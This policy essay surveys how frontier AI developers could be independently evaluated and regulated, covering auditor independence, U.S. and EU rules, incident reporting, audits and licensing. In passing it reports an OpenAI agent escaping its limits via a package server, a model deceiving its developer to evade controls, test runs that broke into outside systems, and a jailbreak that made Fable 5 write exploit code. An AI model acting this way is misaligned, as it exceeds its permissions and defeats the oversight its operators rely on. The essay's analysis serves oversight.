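A company that chooses its evaluator can favour a lenient one without asking for a lenient report. An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much this can matter. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution for the state regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for two years. Plants in the control group chose and paid their own auditors as before. In the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff also remeasured some of these auditors' readings, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accuracy.

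Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants they audited then cut emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new rules, which suggests that incentives explain the change better than the auditors' character or skill.

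The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. It also relied on conditions that AI auditing lacks. Another technician can remeasure the smoke from a chimney, and the law sets a numerical limit for it. A judgement about whether a model might deceive its developer is much harder to check. Gujarat also had enough auditors to assign them at random. There are only a handful of AI evaluators, so random assignment could send a biology specialist to investigate deception. The 80% figure therefore won't carry over to AI, but letting companies choose and pay their auditors is probably dangerous there too.

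Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. In 2025 OpenAI said it offered all of its evaluators compensation, either in money or in free use of its models. It said the compensation never depended on the results and that some evaluators declined it. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and tokens. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts credits for using models.

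Refusing money doesn't make an evaluator fully independent, because the company can still decide not to invite it back. METR acknowledged this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It said it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, set a high bar for contesting redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't tell how the report would have differed if METR hadn't needed the companies' cooperation.

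Control over what evaluators publish used to be even tighter. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 show that assessors needed its written approval before publishing anything and had to keep the contract's terms and the outputs of unreleased models confidential. *Audit Cards* (2025) recommends that evaluation reports disclose the auditor's identity, the scope, the methods, the access, the integrity of the process and how others reviewed the work. Without that information, readers can't tell whether an evaluator who reports no problems was allowed to look for them.

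Even an evaluator that is free to draw its own conclusions may be unable to publish its evidence. For its November report on how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR analysed internal data that the company supplied over about 11 weeks. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details were commercially sensitive and could have given others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a fair reason to redact a report about the dangers of faster AI development, but Anthropic also benefited from the secrecy and made the decision itself.

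A columnist in Financial Express suggests letting an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold. The public version would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for redactions and any serious disagreement. This seems better than leaving the decision to either side, since evaluators can also misjudge what would help an attacker. But it would require another qualified person whom both sides trust, and such people are scarce.

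### Finding enough qualified evaluators

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the supervisors whom regulators station inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners.

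A rough calculation supports him. Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in six of the 141,006 test runs the company searched. If evaluators read a fraction *f* of the records of these runs, chosen at random, their chance of finding at least one of the six is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^6. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 39% of the records, or some 55,000. Six people each reading one record an hour, 40 hours a week, would need more than four years.

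Evaluators can narrow the search with keywords or AI agents, but agents miss things too. Hjalmar Wijk and his colleagues relied heavily on agents to study the attack on Hugging Face, and they warned, in a passage quoted by Mother Jones, that agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

Money is a smaller obstacle for METR than for CAISI, the US government's testers. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months in 2026, about seven times CAISI's annual budget. METR published at least four reviews of Anthropic's and OpenAI's work between 22 September and 5 November. When one evaluator does so many reviews, it can compare companies and learn from each, but its blind spots affect the scrutiny of all of them.

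An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is also an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Companies therefore have some reason to limit access, though they could rely more on better security and less on restricting whom evaluators talk to.

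Many qualified people have worked for the companies they would examine. Brundage, for example, led policy research at OpenAI before he founded AVERI. Former employees know where to look for problems, but they may have friends at the company or own shares in it. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, and Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

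People also move from evaluators to developers. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer may hesitate to embarrass it, and developers worry that evaluators will take their secrets to a rival. US law on financial audits deals with part of this problem. An accounting firm generally can't audit a company for a year after a member of its audit team becomes one of that company's top finance executives. AI evaluators could adopt a similar rule, but the field is so small that each exclusion would remove a large share of the people able to do the work.

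Whole organisations can have conflicts of interest too. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. According to *About Apollo*, Apollo Research sells Watcher, a tool for monitoring coding agents. Watcher gives Apollo income that doesn't depend on evaluations, but AI companies could become customers.

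### An industry standards body

As a possible remedy, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in July 2026 a US-led body to test advanced models, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American securities brokers. By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, according to CNN reporting cited by Rubio-Licht.

FINRA is a private organisation funded by its members. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine brokers or bar them from the industry, while a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees its work. An AI version could collect fees from every developer and assign the evaluators itself, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. Brundage has suggested a similar principle, that "auditees can pay but not select". A shared body could also afford to pay specialists well and keep them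 for years, which would help with the shortage.

Elon Musk has suggested instead that companies, including Chinese ones, test one another's models before release. Rivals have the expertise and a strong motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them. A developer would also be even more reluctant to show its training methods to a competitor than to METR.

The comparison with FINRA has weaknesses. FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms, so no single one can easily dominate it. A body with half a dozen large members would depend on each of them for money and expertise, and they might write rules that suit themselves or keep newcomers out. Self-regulation can also miss serious wrongdoing. In 2009 a review commissioned by FINRA found that the regulator had missed several chances to investigate Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud.

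FINRA's power also comes from the law, which requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. A developer could resign from a purely voluntary body after a finding it disliked and keep selling its models.

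## How governments can require assurance

A developer can resign from a voluntary standards body, but it still has to obey the law wherever it sells its models. Governments can ask for evidence, order companies to publish it, send in auditors, or require official approval before a release. Stronger measures usually take more of a developer's time, though a few useful ones take very little.

### Voluntary testing before release

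The US government was already testing unreleased models when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had been working with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

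The order instead gives the main decision to an intelligence agency. Officials build a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and then give the government access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies, get it. The public may have to wait longer. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed the government 90 days, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

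The order doesn't require any particular action if the government finds a serious problem. It rules out mandatory licensing, and officials share their assessment with the developer only "as appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that dangerous models could slip through if developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a good result would not show whether a model flatters vulnerable users or hides its reasoning.

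The White House finished the framework by early August but kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process "productive", which reveals almost nothing about what the testers found. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unknown.

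The government has reasons for some of this secrecy. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the framework is mainly useful for giving the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would naturally keep private. But the government doesn't have to hide everything. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that officials have long published the thresholds in export rules, such as encryption key length, while keeping their assessment methods classified.

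The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, and publishing the criteria for trusted partners. Both changes seem worthwhile, because neither would reveal the benchmark and the centres already have secure facilities and government contracts.

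CAISI is in a weak position to provide the missing public evidence. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its officials were recently asked to report informally to the White House. Some people hope this will bring the centre more money and attention, while critics fear the White House will soften its findings.

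### Why the government suspended Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. It also gave selected partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Fortune (2026) reports that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

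The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried could also demonstrate the same exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

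Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong.

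If Anthropic's account is right, the suspension did little to protect anyone from the reported technique, because an attacker could have used another model. But Anthropic had an interest in downplaying the problem, and *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) describes the risks that the company and the government worked on as undisclosed. Either way, export control was a poor tool because it separates users by nationality, which doesn't show whether they will misuse a model.

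NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that critics also argued the shutdown gave Chinese developers time to catch up. This seems exaggerated, because the shutdown stopped Anthropic from selling two models for less than three weeks, and the order did not stop its American staff from working on its next model.

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. It could have helped officials decide whether to shut down Fable 5, ask for a repair or leave it alone. But someone other than the developers should check the scores.

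Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. OpenAI complied for about two weeks but said this process shouldn't become the default. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, both concluded that the voluntary scheme amounts to licensing.

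They have a good case, because a company that has seen the government force a rival's best model offline will think hard before refusing a request. Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully require permits without a statute. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the administration did cite one for Fable 5, a 2018 export-control law. Anthropic complied and negotiated, which left open whether a court would have accepted that use of the law.

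### The White House Accord

The accord that six companies signed on 29 September gives the government no power to enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes a one-page document under which each company should have its own controls and safety team, let outsiders check its work, and have a committee of directors track repairs.

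The board committee is the most useful part of the accord, since OpenAI's leaders didn't learn in time about the warnings that preceded the Hugging Face attack. But the committee would see such a warning only if staff were required to pass it on. The accord also allows "audits or evaluations", so a company could satisfy it with a narrow test of one model that doesn't examine the company's conduct.

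### Disclosure and incident reports

California's SB 53 requires some of this disclosure. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which is more than most governments receive.

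A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so bad publicity or a court case is likely to deter a large company more than the fine.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. This suits a field where companies have most of the expertise. But the law doesn't require an outside audit, and the paper says California still needs to strengthen its evaluation system and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

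New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee it.

### Mandatory audits

Under an audit requirement, an auditor checks whether what a company publishes is true. Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits from 2028. If the lead among AI models keeps changing about every seven weeks, it will have changed around eight times before that requirement takes effect.

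The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would create a similar duty nationwide. Like SB 53, it covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Developers' duties would depend on their size and include model cards, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties in these areas.

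In November one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, outlined a rewrite that would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues report that the rewrite would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. This would address an important gap, because a company could gain dangerous abilities that way long before it released anything. But the bill's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text. It is therefore still unclear how auditors would be chosen or what would follow a failed audit.

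Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, though Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government makes any law uncertain. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds needed in each to override a Trump veto.

### The European Union's powers

The European Union already has the power to restrict a model. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The developer must test such a model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Companies that follow the code of practice also send the EU AI Office a safety report on each model.

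Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, including by examining source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic earned revenue at its third-quarter rate for a full year, it could face a fine of up to about $2 billion.

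These powers are four months old and have little track record. The Commission's enforcement of another law, the Digital Services Act, suggests that large fines will take time. It opened proceedings against Elon Musk's social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. The Commission could demand information or restrict a model faster, but the AI Office would first need enough evidence and enough staff who understand the model.

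The AI Act is also limited to models that companies put on the European market, and it largely exempts research and testing beforehand. The Commission may therefore have no authority over an experimental model that a company never intends to sell, even if the model is very dangerous.

### Safety cases and licences

Under most of these rules, a developer can proceed unless the authorities intervene. A government could instead require the developer to convince a regulator that a model is safe before training or releasing it. In British nuclear power, the operator must present a safety case, and the regulator can refuse permission to proceed. Under OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for safety documentation during training, the company would judge its own documents. A law could have a regulator judge them instead and let it stop the training.

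A safety case can address dangers that no test score measures, such as weak isolation or missing monitors. It can also become a way to justify a decision already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and missed the dangers that destroyed it, as Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009. A regulator would need people who can challenge a safety case's argument, and such people are scarce in AI.

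Licensing would apply the same principle to every covered release. A drug company has to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. The agency aims to decide most standard applications within ten months of accepting them for review. If an AI regulator took that long, the leading model could change six times before the regulator reached a decision. A faster regulator would have less time for tests, and the FDA's experience with deadlines suggests that hurried approvals can be worse.

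Frequent updates would also be a problem, since OpenAI was changing GPT-4o about every ten weeks. The FDA has a partial solution for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can describe its planned changes and how it will test them, and then make those changes without a new application. An AI regulator could allow the same for minor updates and require a new review if a model gained a dangerous ability.

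Aviation shows what can happen when a regulator relies too much on the company it regulates. Boeing employees did much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX for the US regulator. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI licensing body with CAISI's budget would probably have to delegate even more to developers.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a less demanding proposal. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the largest systems to report incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Developers could release models without waiting for approval. The government would have a clearer legal basis for stopping a model than it had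 with Fable 5, but it would have to learn about the danger early enough to act.

### Liability and insurance

Liability rules make a developer pay if its model causes harm, so it has a reason to prevent the harm in whatever way works best. The developer doesn't need approval under these rules. Under negligence law, the victim has to show that the developer didn't take reasonable care, which is hard without access to its records. Strict liability removes that burden, but the developer may have to pay for accidents it could not reasonably have prevented.

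The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and make manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Only individuals can claim compensation under these rules, so a company like Hugging Face would have to rely on other laws.

Compulsory insurance could help cover damage too large for a developer to pay for. American nuclear operators must carry about $500 million of private insurance for each site, and if an accident costs more, every operator contributes to a common pool worth about $16 billion. A similar pool would give AI companies a financial reason to care about one another's safety. The pool might still be far too small for a catastrophe, and half a dozen developers would have to fund it, whereas the owners of more than 90 reactors fund the nuclear pool.

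### What the rules would have revealed in 2026

The Hugging Face attack and the release of GPT-6 Astra are useful tests of these instruments because one began inside a company and the other was a public launch. The table assumes each instrument was already in force.

| Instrument | Hugging Face attack | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | Nothing, since OpenAI never meant to release the main model | Hacking ability, revealed only to officials, up to 30 days before trusted partners got access |
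| White House Accord | The message board, if staff had reported it to the board committee in May | Unfinished checks, revealed to the board before release |
| SB 53 | Possibly the attack, by 4 August | The company's risk assessment, on release day |
| Yearly audit | The message board, if auditors came at the right time | Any departure from OpenAI's own rules, probably after release |
| EU powers | Possibly the part played by GPT-5.6 Sol, within days of OpenAI's discovery | The safety report, around release |
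| Safety case before training or testing | Missing monitors, before tests resumed on 7 July | Weaker monitorability, possibly during training |
| Licence to release | Nothing | Weaker monitorability and unfinished tests, before release |
| Liability | Internal records, months or years later in court | Nothing unless someone was harmed |

Rules that apply only to released products would have missed most of the first event. The Kill Switch Act would also have missed most of it, as Broadband Breakfast points out, even though its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's announcement. The Act covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing.

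SB 53 is less clear. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls is a reportable incident only if it happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the attack qualifies. If it did, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it, two weeks after the company voluntarily told the public.

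A duty to report earlier warnings might have prevented the attack, though a shorter deadline would not have. On 16 October, NIST, the US standards agency, published voluntary incident practices with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices define a control incident as a significant action that an agent takes without anyone's instruction and that breaks its operator's limits. They also define a near-miss as a case in which such an incident was a reasonably foreseeable risk.

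By 26 May, OpenAI's agents were using a package server to reach the internet, which would fit one of those definitions. If the law had required a report within 15 days, it would have been due on 10 June, four weeks before the attack began. Even if a regulator hadn't acted on the report, someone at OpenAI would have had to explain the problem in writing, which could have alerted the leaders who later restarted the tests.

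Companies will be reluctant to report near-misses if lawyers can use the reports against them. American aviation lets pilots report many unintentional violations confidentially and avoid a penalty if they report within ten days. AI law could offer similar protection for prompt reports, with exceptions for deliberate wrongdoing and for accidents that harm outsiders.

Auditors making one annual visit on a random day would have had about a 12% chance of arriving between 26 May and the start of the attack on 8 July, and they would also have had to look at the right messages. Auditors with continuous access would have had a much better chance of finding them.

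Disclosure worked much better with Astra. OpenAI's system card told the public on release day that the model was harder to monitor, and OpenAI had warned about its hacking ability four weeks earlier. But readers of the card had no time to object before customers got the model. Only a safety case or a licence would have forced OpenAI to justify the loss of monitorability to a regulator that could refuse approval. The regulator might still have approved Astra, since much of OpenAI's evidence about the model's behaviour was favourable.

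### Objections to binding rules

Some critics say that models change faster than rules can, which is true of detailed technical requirements. A threshold of 10^26 training operations may cover a harmless model and miss a smaller one that became dangerous through better post-training. Lawmakers can put such thresholds in regulations that officials review every year. A duty to report when an agent escapes its limits should stay useful much longer, because it doesn't depend on how developers build the agent.

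The objection that audits reward paperwork is harder to answer. If an auditor checks only whether a company followed its own framework, the company has a reason to write a vague one. The Nimrod case shows that even a long document in a mature industry can miss the danger it was meant to find. Auditors should therefore choose some records themselves, repeat some tests and speak to staff without managers present. This would cost more and would not fully solve the problem.

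National rules are also hard to apply to foreign and open models. Semafor, citing Politico, reports that the American framework covers only top-tier models from US developers. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could write the same exploit as Fable 5, and switching off an American model does little if people can use a Chinese one instead. The EU can act against a foreign developer that sells in Europe, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

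This is a strong argument against expecting national rules to prevent misuse. It is weaker against rules on testing and internal use, because an agent that escapes from an American laboratory can do damage regardless of what Chinese companies release.

Critics on the other side say that voluntary schemes cannot stop a release, and legally this is true of Executive Order 14409 and the accord. The government still got Fable 5 withdrawn and GPT-5.6 limited within a month of the order. But this depended on an administration willing to use other powers, and companies had no published standard to help them predict its decisions. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a research institute, says that voluntary reports have "proven insufficient" and wants mandatory reporting, powers to investigate and more visibility into internal use. The two events of 2026 support giving these measures priority over a full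 licensing system, because they would take developers far less time and would have applied to the attack as well as the launch.

| Instrument | Strength | Cost in speed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pre-release access | A request, with export controls in the background | Up to 30 days | OpenAI submitted Astra, but the results are secret |
| White House Accord | A public promise | Small | Too new to judge |
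| Disclosure and incident reports | Legal duties with small fines | Days of staff time | In force in California, but the definitions may exclude important test incidents |
| Mandatory audits | Depends on auditors' access and what follows a failure | Weeks, mostly alongside other work | Results from pollution audits favour independent selection, with little experience in AI |
| EU enforcement | Inspection, restriction, recall and large fines | Small unless the Commission intervenes | Powers only since August 2026 |
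| Shutdown orders | Can halt a covered system | None until an order, then severe | The Fable 5 suspension shows that a government can act quickly, but with a crude tool |
| Safety cases with a regulator's approval | Can stop training or release | Weeks or months | Long use in nuclear power, with the Nimrod as a warning |
| Licensing | No release without approval | Probably months | Long use for drugs and aircraft, including serious failures |
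| Liability and insurance | Compensation after harm | No fixed delay | Lawsuits are pending, and insurers have few past cases to price from |
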